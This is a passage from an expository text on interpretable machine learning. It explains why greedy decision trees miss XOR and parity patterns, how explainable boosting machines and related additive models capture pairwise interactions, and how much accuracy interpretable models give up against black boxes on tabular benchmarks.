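Greedy programs can miss this short tree because of how they score each question. CART chooses the question that most reduces a measure of how mixed the groups are. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) gives the measure as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of defaulters. It equals 1 for an evenly mixed group and 0 for a group in which everyone defaults or everyone repays. In the currency example, it is 1 before the first question. It is still 1 in both groups after a question about income, so the gain is zero, and the same is true of the question about the loan.

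If the records held only these two features, this would hardly matter. The program could pick either question first, and the other would then separate the borrowers perfectly. But with many irrelevant features, chance differences in the sample determine the first question. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features, only two of which matter. If the program in effect picks at random, it takes seven questions on average to reach one of the two. Seven questions divide the records into groups that each hold less than 1% of the total. With 200 features the average is 67 questions, and no data set is large enough to halve 67 times.

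Theoretical results confirm this. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) notes that on XOR, a greedy tree guided by correlation may grow to a size on the order of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of features, before it does better than guessing. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves a lower bound on the error of any greedy tree on XOR, which holds unless the number of training cases grows exponentially with the number of features. A similar bound applies to ensembles of greedy trees.

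The problem also arises with numerical features. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) considers a square divided into four quadrants, with opposite quadrants belonging to the same class. A greedy program makes its first cut at a random position, then cuts each side through the middle in the other direction. The resulting tree almost always misclassifies some cases, but it makes no errors if the first cut goes through the middle.

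*Universal guarantees for decision tree induction* points out that no impurity measure can ensure that a greedy algorithm finds a good small tree whenever one exists. CART and C4.5 differ mainly in their impurity measures and in details such as pruning, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which traces the greedy approach back to the 1960s.

Real data are rarely balanced, which helps greedy programs somewhat. If 60% of borrowers have a euro income and, independently, 60% have a euro loan, the default rate is 40% among people with a euro income and 60% among the rest, so a first question about income already helps predict default. But *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) shows that small random departures from balance do not always solve the problem.

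The failure on XOR comes from learning trees greedily rather than from trees themselves, and looking a few steps ahead works better. Babbar and colleagues construct data in which half the features determine the outcome almost completely, but only in combination, while the other half correlate with it weakly. A greedy tree uses only the weak features and stays barely above 50% accuracy. LicketySPLIT, a variant of their SPLIT method, rates each possible first question by the accuracy of the greedy tree that would follow it, and gets almost every case right. Programs that compare whole models, such as CORELS and GOSDT, don't depend on the gain from a single question.

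### Parity and the staircase

Some patterns are hard to express as rules, whatever algorithm learns them. *Parity* extends XOR to k yes-or-no features, with a positive outcome when an odd number of them are "yes". Changing any single feature reverses the outcome, so a path in a decision tree that omits even one feature ends in a leaf with both positive and negative cases. Every path must therefore test all k features, and the tree needs 2ᵏ leaves. In a set of rules for the positive class, each rule must also test every feature, so it covers only one combination. Half of all combinations are positive, so the set needs 2ᵏ⁻¹ rules with k conditions each.

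| Features (k) | Leaves in a tree | Rules for the positive class | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 10 |

The pattern is easy to describe as whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. But the model needs 1,024 leaves or 512 rules to express it, more than anyone could take in, because each condition may test only one feature.

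The same restriction makes a much more ordinary pattern hard to represent. Suppose the bank should refuse anyone whose debt is greater than their income. On a chart of debt against income, the boundary is the diagonal line y = x. A tree that compares one feature at a time with a fixed number can only make horizontal and vertical cuts, so it approximates the diagonal with a staircase.

The number of steps needed depends on the error the bank will accept. Suppose incomes and debts are spread evenly and independently over the same range. If the bank divides incomes into ten equal bands and uses the best debt limit in each, the ten rules misclassify 2.5% of applicants. Cutting the error to 1% takes 25 bands, and no finite number of bands eliminates it. An additive score represents this boundary exactly, because debt minus income is the sum of one term for each feature. Trees can't match the diagonal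 exactly, but they can represent XOR, which additive models cannot.

Friedman and Popescu count linear patterns among the hardest for rules to capture, especially when many features contribute. Their method, RuleFit, extracts rules from an ensemble of trees and predicts with a weighted sum of them, which can also include the original features as linear terms. They tested it on simulated data with 100 features, of which five had a strongly non-linear joint effect, 30 had linear effects and the rest had none. Linear terms alone were the least accurate, rules alone were somewhat better, and the combination was the most accurate.

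As a more general remedy, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, imagine a tree whose questions could involve several features, with a penalty for complicated questions. The question "is debt greater than income?" would then replace the whole staircase of single-feature questions. They concede that searching for good questions would be extremely slow, because the number of possible questions grows exponentially.

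Rules can capture feature interactions. A rule with two conditions expresses an interaction, and enough rules can express any pattern in yes-or-no features, but the number of rules a person can read is limited. Rules also have the advantage of showing how the model used the features behind a decision. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) distinguishes explanations that do this from those that only identify the features, and places decision trees and chains of rules in the first group.

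If a model adds up several rules, a rule with two conditions doesn't prove that the whole model contains an interaction. Suppose one rule adds a point for late payments with high debt and another adds a point for late payments without high debt. Together they add a point for late payments regardless of debt. Friedman and Popescu therefore look for interactions in the complete sum. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes their test as measuring the fraction of the variation in the model's output that remains after subtracting the additive effects. The article adds that a rule with several conditions may only reflect the separate effects of correlated features.

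### How often real data are this hard

Exact parity must be rare in data such as bank records. Under parity, each additional bad sign would reverse the prediction, whereas late payments and high debt usually raise the risk of default whatever else is in the record. Weaker interactions are common, though, and their importance varies greatly between data sets.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, fitted the same kind of additive model to six public data sets twice, first with single-feature functions only and then with functions of pairs as well. For the first three data sets, the table gives the root mean square error, which measures the typical size of an error (lower is better). For the others, it gives the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (higher is better).

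| Data set | Single features only | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 99.8 | 49.4 |
| California house prices (error) | 0.550 | 0.462 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival (ranking) | 0.857 | 0.865 |
| Income above a threshold (ranking) | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes (ranking) | 0.829 | 0.831 |

Adding pairwise interactions halved the error for bike rentals, presumably because commuting makes the effect of the hour of the day differ between working days and weekends. It reduced the error by 16% for house prices and 4% for wine, and made almost no difference for the three yes-or-no outcomes.

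Interactions among three or more features are harder to assess. In *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions*, Watanabe, Kuramata and colleagues (2021) fitted an additive model with pairwise interactions, then trained an uninterpretable term on the remaining error using all the features. This term should have helped a lot if higher-order interactions mattered, but it reduced test error by about 1% on California house prices and by less than half a percent on a survey of café customers. Accuracy improved more than this when they required some of the functions to move in only one direction, so that more rooms could never lower a predicted house price. They conclude that single features and pairs explain most of both data sets.

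The test used only two data sets, and it could easily miss a pattern like parity, because the extra term consists of boosted trees, each trained greedily to correct the errors of those before it. Koike's bike data may also contain interactions beyond pairs. He tested a neural network and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and the better of the two had an error of 40.6, compared with 49.4 for the additive model with pairs. Other differences between the models could also explain the difference in error.

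Hard cases are probably more common when a single feature tells you little on its own, as with a pixel in an image. Seet and colleagues think trees can't compete with neural networks on images and language because a question about one feature reveals almost nothing in those domains.

### Additive models with pair terms

Rule-based models can express interactions of any order but may need too many rules. Additive models take the opposite approach and limit the order from the start. A *generalized additive model* (GAM) has one function per feature, and the extended version adds functions for some pairs:

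g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a constant, and the *link function* g sets the scale on which the terms add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, g usually converts a probability into log-odds.

The best-known program of this type is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released with *InterpretML*, a free software package from Microsoft. Each function in an EBM is a lookup table, so a prediction takes only lookups and additions. Suppose the constant in a loan model is −2.0. An applicant's income adds 0.3, late payments 1.1, debt 0.4, and the particular combination of late payments and debt 0.2. The total is 0, which means a 50% risk of default. These numbers are the whole calculation, so listing them explains the prediction faithfully.

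*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2026) describes how an EBM learns these tables.

1. The program divides each numerical feature into bands, such as ranges of income. It starts with the constant that best fits the training data and sets every function to zero.
2. It takes the first feature and computes the error that remains for each training case. It fits a small tree to these errors using that feature alone, then adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the feature's function.
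3. It updates the errors, does the same for the second feature, and continues until it has gone through them all.
4. It repeats the round many times. All the trees for one feature add up to a single step-shaped curve, which a person can plot.
5. Once the single-feature functions are complete, it selects the pairs that seem to interact and fits their functions in the same way.

The small steps and the strict rotation make the order of the features unimportant. They also help with correlated features such as salary and total income. If the program fitted salary completely before it started on income, it would attribute all of their shared effect to salary, whereas small steps divide that effect between the two.

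For step 5, EBMs use FAST, a method Lou and colleagues published in 2013. It ranks all pairs of features by how much each pair would reduce the error left by the single-feature functions. For each pair, it tries one cut on each feature, which divides the cases into four groups, and calculates how much of the error disappears if each group gets its own correction. In the currency example, the single-feature functions are flat and every borrower has a predicted risk of 50%. The four groups then have errors of plus or minus 50 percentage points, and the corrections remove them completely. Because FAST examines two features together, it detects the XOR pattern that a greedy tree misses.

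A pair function is usually shown as a *heat map*, a grid with one feature along each side and colours that show the size of the contribution. For the currency example, the map would have two cells that raise the risk and two that lower it, and a reader could recognise the mismatch at once.

Additive models with pairwise terms can't represent three-way parity. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one or all three of three conditions hold, with all eight combinations equally common. For any fixed values of two conditions, the third splits the borrowers evenly between default and repayment. Every heat map is therefore blank, FAST has no basis for selecting any pair, and the best fit is again a 50% risk for everyone. (As with XOR, a well-chosen score with a threshold could get all but one of the combinations right, but ordinary fitting wouldn't find it.) Four rules with three conditions each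 would describe the pattern exactly, so the claim that an interpretable model can't express an interaction is true here of additive models with pairs, but not of rules.

Watanabe and colleagues give the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ as another example that pair models approximate badly. This again depends on the scale. If all four features are positive, the logarithm of the product is the sum of their logarithms, so an additive model with a logarithmic link function can fit it without interaction terms.

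An additive model could also include functions of three or more features. But 100 features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four, so there are soon too many to search or for a reader to examine. A single heat map also can't show a function of three features.

### One model with several readings

Even when a model includes only pairwise interactions, its curves and heat maps may not have a definite meaning. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out that effects can move between the single-feature functions and the pair function without changing any prediction. Suppose a model adds one point to an applicant's score for having both late payments and high debt, and nothing otherwise. The table gives three ways of writing that model. For any given applicant, all three rows add up to the same score.

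| Version | Constant | Late payments alone (no / yes) | High debt alone (no / yes) | Pair: neither | Pair: just one | Pair: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 / +1 | 0 / +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.25 / +0.25 | −0.25 / +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

A reader of version A would conclude that neither feature matters by itself. In version B, each feature is harmful, and the combination appears to soften the harm. The displays contradict each other, yet the bank would make the same decisions with any of them.

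Lengerich and colleagues therefore propose a convention, the *functional ANOVA*, under which the pair function contains only what the single-feature functions can't express. Their program calculates the average of each row and column of a heat map, subtracts it from the cells, and adds it to the corresponding single-feature function. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero, then moves the averages of the single-feature functions into the constant. These steps don't change the predictions. In the example, they produce Version C, provided all four combinations are equally common.

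After this procedure, known as *purification*, "both conditions hold" and "at least one condition holds" have the same single-feature functions, and their heat maps differ only in sign, even though they look like different kinds of interaction. In both cases, the interaction is an XOR pattern added to two separate effects.

Ordinary regression has a related problem. Whether a feature appears to have an effect separate from its interactions can depend on where its zero point is set. For example, the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has a term for each feature plus an interaction. It equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, so if both features are measured from −1 instead of 0, only their product and a constant remain.

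Purification makes the display unique for a given population, because the averages depend on how common each combination of features is. Lengerich and colleagues consider several ways to estimate this, including using the frequencies in the training data and weighting all combinations equally. Two banks could use the same model and get different purified curves because their applicants differ. That is reasonable if the curve is meant to describe the average effect among a bank's own applicants, but whoever publishes the curve should say which population it describes.

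Lengerich and colleagues found large differences, including contradictions, between the displays before and after purification in models trained on real data. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) applies the same procedure to tree ensembles before plotting their effects. Krúpová and colleagues do not take this precaution in their insurance study. They acknowledge that adding a pair can change a single feature's apparent contribution, but leave the issue out of scope.

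The problem affects what a person can conclude from a display more than it affects the explanation of an individual prediction's total. In versions A and B, an applicant with late payments and low debt gets zero points. In version A nothing applies, while in version B a one-point penalty and a one-point reduction cancel out. Both calculations give the correct score, so treating one of them as showing *the* contribution of late payments requires a convention.

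### Fewer terms and simpler shapes

An additive model also becomes unreadable if it has too many terms. An EBM keeps at least one function for every feature, even an irrelevant one, and it can include many pairs of features. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble, 2023) describes a default of ten pairs. Koike's more recent experiments used a default of five pairs per feature, so a model with 21 features could have 105 heat maps as well as 21 curves.

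Greenwell and colleagues trained an EBM to predict how fast the nerve disease ALS would progress in patients, using 1,822 records with 369 features. It had 379 terms. They then used a method called the LASSO, which gives each term a new weight and penalises the total of the weights, so that many of them fall to zero. Only 19 terms remained, and the test error hardly changed. (They chose the strength of the penalty with the same test data, so the result may be slightly flattering.)

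Their shorter model illustrates the problem of multiple readings. The LASSO kept all ten pairs, each of which includes the feature Onset.Delta, presumably the time since the disease began. But it removed that feature's own function. A doctor looking for the effect of time since onset would have to piece it together from ten heat maps. Purification could restore a separate curve, but this would add a twentieth term.

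Other work tries to choose better pairs from the start. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabDistill, which chooses them using a *tabular foundation model*. This is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, so that it can make predictions for a new table from examples without further training. Jia and colleagues mainly use TabPFN, which was trained on artificial tables.

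TabDistill gives TabPFN the bank's records, then masks different combinations of features for each case and measures how the predictions change. A second program finds the groups of up to three features that best explain those changes. TabDistill counts how often each group appears across the cases and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM, which learns a function for each group from the original data.

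Jia and colleagues tested this approach on parity by generating outcomes from a few parity patterns, each involving at most three features, and adding noise. The hardest version had 15 features, which allow 32,768 possible patterns, and only 400 training cases. TabPFN performed strongly, especially when very few patterns were present. Large-scale training on artificial tables may therefore help with the interactions that greedy trees miss, at least when those interactions involve few features.

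They also compared TabDistill with FAST and RuleFit on 79 real and artificial benchmark data sets, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. On tasks that predict a number, when the EBM was limited to one interaction, the average rank by error size was 1.8 for TabDistill, 3.6 for FAST and 6.7 for RuleFit. With eight interactions, the ranks were much closer, at 4.2, 4.9 and 4.7. The choice of interactions therefore matters most when the model has few of them, which is also when a person can still read it. On one measure for yes-or-no outcomes, FAST did slightly better than TabDistill when the model had five or six interactions. Ranks don't measure the size of the gains, and seven of the nine methods ranked were variants of TabDistill.

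In a test on 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill selected a three-way interaction between latitude, longitude and model type. The geographical pattern of prices differed between sport and other models. FAST can't select this combination because it considers only pairs. A reader can inspect the interaction with a separate price map for each model type, but only because there are few types.

The final EBM is still interpretable when a black box chooses its terms, because the network has no part in its predictions and anyone can check the sum. However, it becomes harder to explain why the EBM includes a particular interaction, and Jia and colleagues warn that spurious or unstable interactions may carry over from the foundation model. The calculation also takes a lot of computing time for large data sets.

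Koike argues that the irregular contours of an EBM's heat maps are often too complicated to interpret or check against expert knowledge. His alternative, BAM, restricts each pair function to a single smooth hill or valley with a centre, a height, a direction and adjustable widths. Each hill or valley is like a rule with two conditions, except that its effect fades gradually instead of stopping at a threshold. In a model of survival on the Titanic, for example, one hill raises the predicted chance for women in first class, one valley lowers it for older passengers in third class, and a third component raises it further for women travelling without siblings or a spouse.

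The simplification reduces accuracy. With 15 components, BAM's error on the bike data was 66.0, much better than the 99.8 of an EBM without pairs but worse than the 49.4 of an EBM with them. On house prices, wine, income and diabetes, BAM was less accurate than even the EBM without pairs. Koike describes the results as comparable to standard additive models, which is fair for some of these differences but generous for house prices, where BAM's error was 0.589 and that of the EBM without pairs was 0.550.

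BAM's training is also sensitive to its random starting point. Koike trained the model ten times for each test and kept the version that best fitted the training data. He leaves open whether different sets of hills could represent nearly the same function. He compares the plots himself but reports no test of whether other people understand them better.

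## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

People who say that interpretability reduces accuracy may mean that it must do so on any data, or only that it usually does on a certain kind of data, such as bank records or photographs.

The claim that it must is true of the training data. Suppose a bank compares all short rule lists with a larger class of models that includes those lists. The best model in the larger class fits the past loans at least as well as the best rule list, because it could always be that rule list. But the bank wants to predict new loans, and a larger class also offers more ways to fit chance patterns in the old ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* gives a standard limit on this risk. For a class of |F| models and n training cases, the following holds for every model in the class with probability at least 1 − δ:

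error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 10,000 past loans and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.9 percentage points for a class of a million models and 10.8 points for a class of 10¹⁰⁰. These are upper limits, and the real difference is often much smaller. Still, they show how restricting a model's form can reduce this difference enough to offset a worse fit to the past loans.

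A few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that interpretable models must be less accurate. The three-rule list for Broward County did as well as random forests. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition and told entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and an additive model she helped build won one of the prizes. She also criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. The chart isn't based on data, and its axes have no units.

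The weaker claim, that interpretable models usually give up some accuracy, is harder to dismiss. Rudin believes that simple and complex models often don't differ significantly in accuracy on tables with meaningful columns, and she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. This is one researcher's experience, though it is broad. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older analysis by Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. This supports trying a simple model first, but the lost predictive power could be worth a lot of money to a bank.

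### The Rashomon set argument

One could explain the success of simple models by supposing that the world is simple. Rudin prefers a different explanation, which Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work out in detail. It starts from the Rashomon set of near-best models, which takes its name from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. A model belongs to the set if

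its training error ≤ the training error of the best model + θ,

where θ is a small tolerance. If the best model misclassifies 20% of past loans and θ is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 21% belongs. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

A bank can rarely identify a single best model from a limited number of past loans. If a large and varied collection of models fits those loans about equally well, some of the models are probably simple. Semenova and colleagues work through an artificial case in which the simple models are drawn at random from 100,000 complex ones. The table shows how many simple models the bank would need to be 99% sure that the best of them comes close to the best complex model.

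| Share of complex models that are nearly as good as the best | Simple models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 5% | 104 |

If one model in 100 is good, the chance that none of 526 randomly picked models is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. The rest of the 1% allows for an unlucky sample of loans.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that rule lists are not a random sample from the space of neural networks. For more realistic cases, they need two conditions. A small change in a model must cause only a small change in its measured error, and the simple class must *cover* the complex one, meaning every complex model has a simple model close to it. If both conditions hold, a large Rashomon set guarantees that an accurate simple model exists.

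The conclusion depends heavily on the covering condition. In the earlier example of borrowers whose income and loan are in different currencies, a bank could train thousands of accurate networks, and no additive model without pair terms would come close to any of them, although a tree with four leaves would match them all. So the bank can't tell from even a very large Rashomon set which kind of simple model to look for, or whether the kind it prefers will work.

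The bank also can't check whether the guarantee applies, because that depends on how every model would perform on new cases. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms, which takes little effort, and seeing whether they reach similar accuracy. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and the harder search for an accurate interpretable model is more likely to succeed. This is reasonable advice, but the algorithms may also reach similar accuracy because they are all flexible enough to capture a pattern that no simple model can express.

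They also describe a way to decide how complex a model should be. On all 52 public data sets they tried, allowing deeper trees or higher-degree formulas at first reduced the training error. The error then levelled off, while the share of good models in the growing class kept falling. They recommend choosing the level of complexity at which the error levels off.

Rudin sees the instability of learned trees as an advantage, because an expert can choose the most sensible of many good trees without losing accuracy. Loan applicants may see it differently, since two equally accurate trees can produce different decisions for the same person.

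### Repairing the data

Most accuracy comparisons run every algorithm on the same fixed dataset. Rudin argues that this leaves out one of the main benefits of an interpretable model: analysts can find faults in the data, correct them and retrain.

Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, cable records going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The large gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how they had been produced. The team's most accurate models were short and used meaningful features. She concludes that in such a project more interpretability leads to better accuracy, the opposite of the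 usual trade-off.

The case is good evidence that work on the data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. It is weaker evidence against black boxes, because the team can also train a black box on the repaired data. Post-hoc explanations may also reveal some faults. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the images, which identified the type of machine. She says that an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have exposed the problem. This supports using models that analysts can inspect in some way, and interpretable models make that inspection easier and more reliable.

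### Comparisons among interpretable models

Published comparisons need some caution. Rudin notes that journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains, which encourages researchers to tune their own method carefully and its rivals carelessly. Supporters of interpretable models have the same incentive. IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks, beat EBMs in the study that introduced it. But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that EBMs were often more accurate when they could use pairwise interactions, which the IGANN study had turned off.

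*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is one of the largest comparisons of interpretable models. It covers 216 real data sets, 137 for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for classification (predicting a yes or no). It counts sixteen methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but only twelve are distinct because four appear in both groups. It tries up to 50 combinations of settings for each method on each part of a data set, then tests the method on unseen cases.

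In regression, the ranking was fairly stable. EBMs came first, followed by IGANN, polynomial regression with a penalty on the number of terms, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. The difference in scores between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. Decision trees and plain linear models were in the lowest group. EBMs, IGANN and symbolic regression also ranked highest when the test cases had a different range of outcomes from the training cases.

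In classification there was no such order. EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other methods overlapped. The study also tested whether properties of a data set, such as its size and how far it departs from a straight-line pattern, could predict how well the models would do. These properties explained 64% of the variation in average performance for regression but only 28% for classification, and they were almost no use for predicting which of two classifiers would do better.

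Training time varied far more than accuracy. GOSDT, the optimal tree learner, took about 100 times as long as an ordinary greedy program. Its trees were considerably smaller but slightly less accurate than the greedy trees, which the study limited to six levels.

The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how much accuracy interpretable models give up. But it does show that the answer depends on the choice of interpretable model. In regression, the loss in accuracy will usually look larger if a black box is compared with a linear model than if it is compared with an EBM.

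The same study describes a narrower 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, who focused on additive models and found strong evidence against a general trade-off between performance and interpretability. EBMs and IGANN were among the methods that no alternative beat on both. That result depends on how interpretability is scored, and Kruschel and colleagues gave decision trees a low score, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* finds counter-intuitive.

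### Comparisons with black boxes

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares simple models with black boxes on seven public data sets, using the macro F1 score. For each class, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's cases that the model finds. The macro score is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, and a perfect score is 1.

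| Data set | Classes | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | XGBoost's lead over the better simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churn Modeling | 2 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Credit_g | 2 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Adult | 2 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spambase | 2 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car | more than 2 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Covertype | more than 2 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
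| Gesture Phase | more than 2 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

XGBoost is more accurate than both simple models on every data set. On the first four, its lead over the better simple model is small, but which simple model is better varies by data set. On Covertype and especially Gesture Phase, both simple models are far behind. Black-box models also vary in accuracy, and a random forest did slightly worse than the single tree on Covertype and Car.

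Interactions probably explain some of these differences. All the features in Car are categorical. If logistic regression gives each category its own weight, it is as flexible as any additive model without pairwise terms, so its poor score next to a single tree's suggests that combinations of features matter. But logistic regression does worst on all three data sets with more than two classes, and the macro score may contribute to this, because it weights all classes equally and a model that never predicts a rare class scores zero for it.

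Interactions can't be the whole explanation where the tree also falls behind, because a tree can represent them. On Gesture Phase, the greedy tree may have missed some interactions, or it may have been too coarse to approximate smooth curves and diagonal boundaries well. XGBoost can approximate these more closely because it adds up many trees. Separating the two causes would require fitting an additive model with and without pairwise interactions, as Koike did on other data.

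Gesture Phase also shows that similar scores across different models, an indirect sign of a large Rashomon set, can wrongly suggest that a tree will do as well. Three black boxes (a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost) scored between 0.596 and 0.638, but a tree scored 0.448.

Elhadri and colleagues would reply that their own model, XNNTab, is an interpretable model for these data. It matched XGBoost on Gesture Phase, with a score of 0.634, and on Churn Modeling, with 0.752, but was still behind it on Covertype, with 0.878. XNNTab starts with an ordinary neural network. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then converts the first network's internal signals into a combination of learned features, only some of which are active for any given case. The final prediction is a weighted sum of these features. To give each feature a meaning, a separate program searches for a short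 if-then rule that describes the training cases in which the feature is strongly active.

XNNTab seems to recover much of the accuracy that interpretable models give up, but it loses some readability. Its weighted sum is readable, but its rules are a kind of post-hoc explanation. Each rule has only about two conditions, and the rules shown for the Adult data describe between 24% and 82% of the cases that strongly activate their features, so a reader who relies on them will often not know why a feature was active. Explaining one prediction also takes an average of 29 active features on Adult and 115 on Covertype. Elhadri and colleagues call the model "fully interpretable", which is hard to defend because they concede that the rules are post-hoc and sometimes incomplete.

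### EBMs against the strongest tabular models

Boosted trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost were long the strongest models for tabular data, but newer neural networks and tabular foundation models now compete with them. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up a public ranking that they intend to keep up to date. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or artificial origin. *Position* (2026) counts 30 of the 51 as yes-or-no tasks, eight as classification tasks with more than two classes and 13 as regression tasks.

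The first version of the ranking compared 16 models, including EBMs and linear models but no single trees or rule lists. CatBoost came first when each model used only its best settings. When Erickson and colleagues averaged the predictions of many versions of each model, the top four were TabM (a neural network), LightGBM, RealMLP (another neural network) and CatBoost. All four are black boxes, so EBMs placed fifth at best, even though the EBM developers had supplied the range of settings to try.

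TabArena compared foundation models separately because some only accept tables of limited size. On the 33 data sets with at most 10,000 training cases and 500 features, TabPFNv2 beat the other models by a large margin. TabICL, a similar model, works with up to 100,000 training cases but only predicts classes. Two of the researchers behind TabArena also helped develop TabPFNv2, and another helped develop both RealMLP and TabICL. Many medical and credit data sets are small, so foundation models compete with simple models on data where simple models might have been expected to give up the least accuracy.

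The ranking doesn't measure how much accuracy an EBM gives up, because it uses Elo scores, which depend on how often one model beats another, not by how much. A gap of 400 points means that the higher-ranked model should win about ten times out of eleven. A bank would need to know the size of the difference on its own data. In Koike's bike-rental test, for example, the best black box had an error about 18% lower than an EBM with pairs.

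Averaging many versions of a model can also make it harder to interpret. Nobody can follow an average of 50 trees the way they can follow a single tree. Averaging 50 EBMs that predict a number still produces a sum of curves and heat maps, but the sum may be longer because different versions may use different pairs of features.

This doesn't contradict the experience of the power-grid project. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the models on the data as it was, and that building better features could raise accuracy and change the ranking.

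### Images, sound and text

The case for simple models is much weaker when the features have no fixed meaning. A column called "late payments" means the same thing for every borrower, but the pixel in row 40, column 60 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next.

Simple models can handle images if each pixel means the same thing in every image. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* shows a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones with a single weight for each pixel. Ink at the left and right sides counts towards a zero. This works because the digits are centered, and it would fail if someone wrote a one near the edge. For general photographs, deep networks learn useful features from the pixels, and Rudin agrees that they have a major advantage in accuracy.

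Rudin argues that part of a deep network can be interpretable. In a design by Chen, Li and colleagues, the network learns *prototypes*, which are parts of training images that are typical of a class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it compares parts of the image with its prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. It can then show which parts of the bird resembled which prototypes. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on. The network uses the similarities to make its prediction, rather than producing them afterwards to explain it. But a deep network still computes them, and a person can see that it treats two patches as similar without learning whether it does so because of the colour, the outline or the background.

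Some text tasks can be reduced to tabular data, but others can't. The Spambase dataset represents each email by word frequencies and similar counts, and logistic regression scored 0.921 on it against 0.957 for XGBoost. Word counts don't preserve word order, so tasks that depend on it need models that process whole sentences, including the language models that some researchers now train to be interpretable.

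### Rudin's proposed ban

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid organisations to use a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The seller would have to show that no such model exists. She thinks this would rule out commercial recidivism scores and possibly credit scores. Companies would lose the income from selling secret predictions, so she suggests that public bodies or charities could pay a lump sum for a model and then publish it. She accepts that too broad a ban could discourage companies from useful work.

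The effect of the ban depends heavily on how "same level" is defined. XGBoost beat both logistic regression and the decision tree on all seven data sets in the comparison by Elhadri and colleagues, sometimes by as little as 0.015. If any lead is enough, a seller could nearly always escape the ban. Small leads are also hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose a black box and a rule list disagree about 100 of 1,000 test loans, and the black box is right about 55 of them. The black box is one percentage point more accurate, but 100 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. A workable law would have to set a margin within which models count as equally accurate, and that margin should presumably be smaller for a cancer diagnosis than for a small loan.

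The law would also have to define what counts as interpretable. XNNTab would qualify under its developers' definition, even though a typical prediction on one data set uses 115 active features. A seller also has little reason to search hard for an interpretable model that would force its own product off the market. Optimal learners could help because they can prove that no rule list or tree of a given size fits the training data better than the one they found. A regulator could ask for that proof instead of trusting the seller's search.

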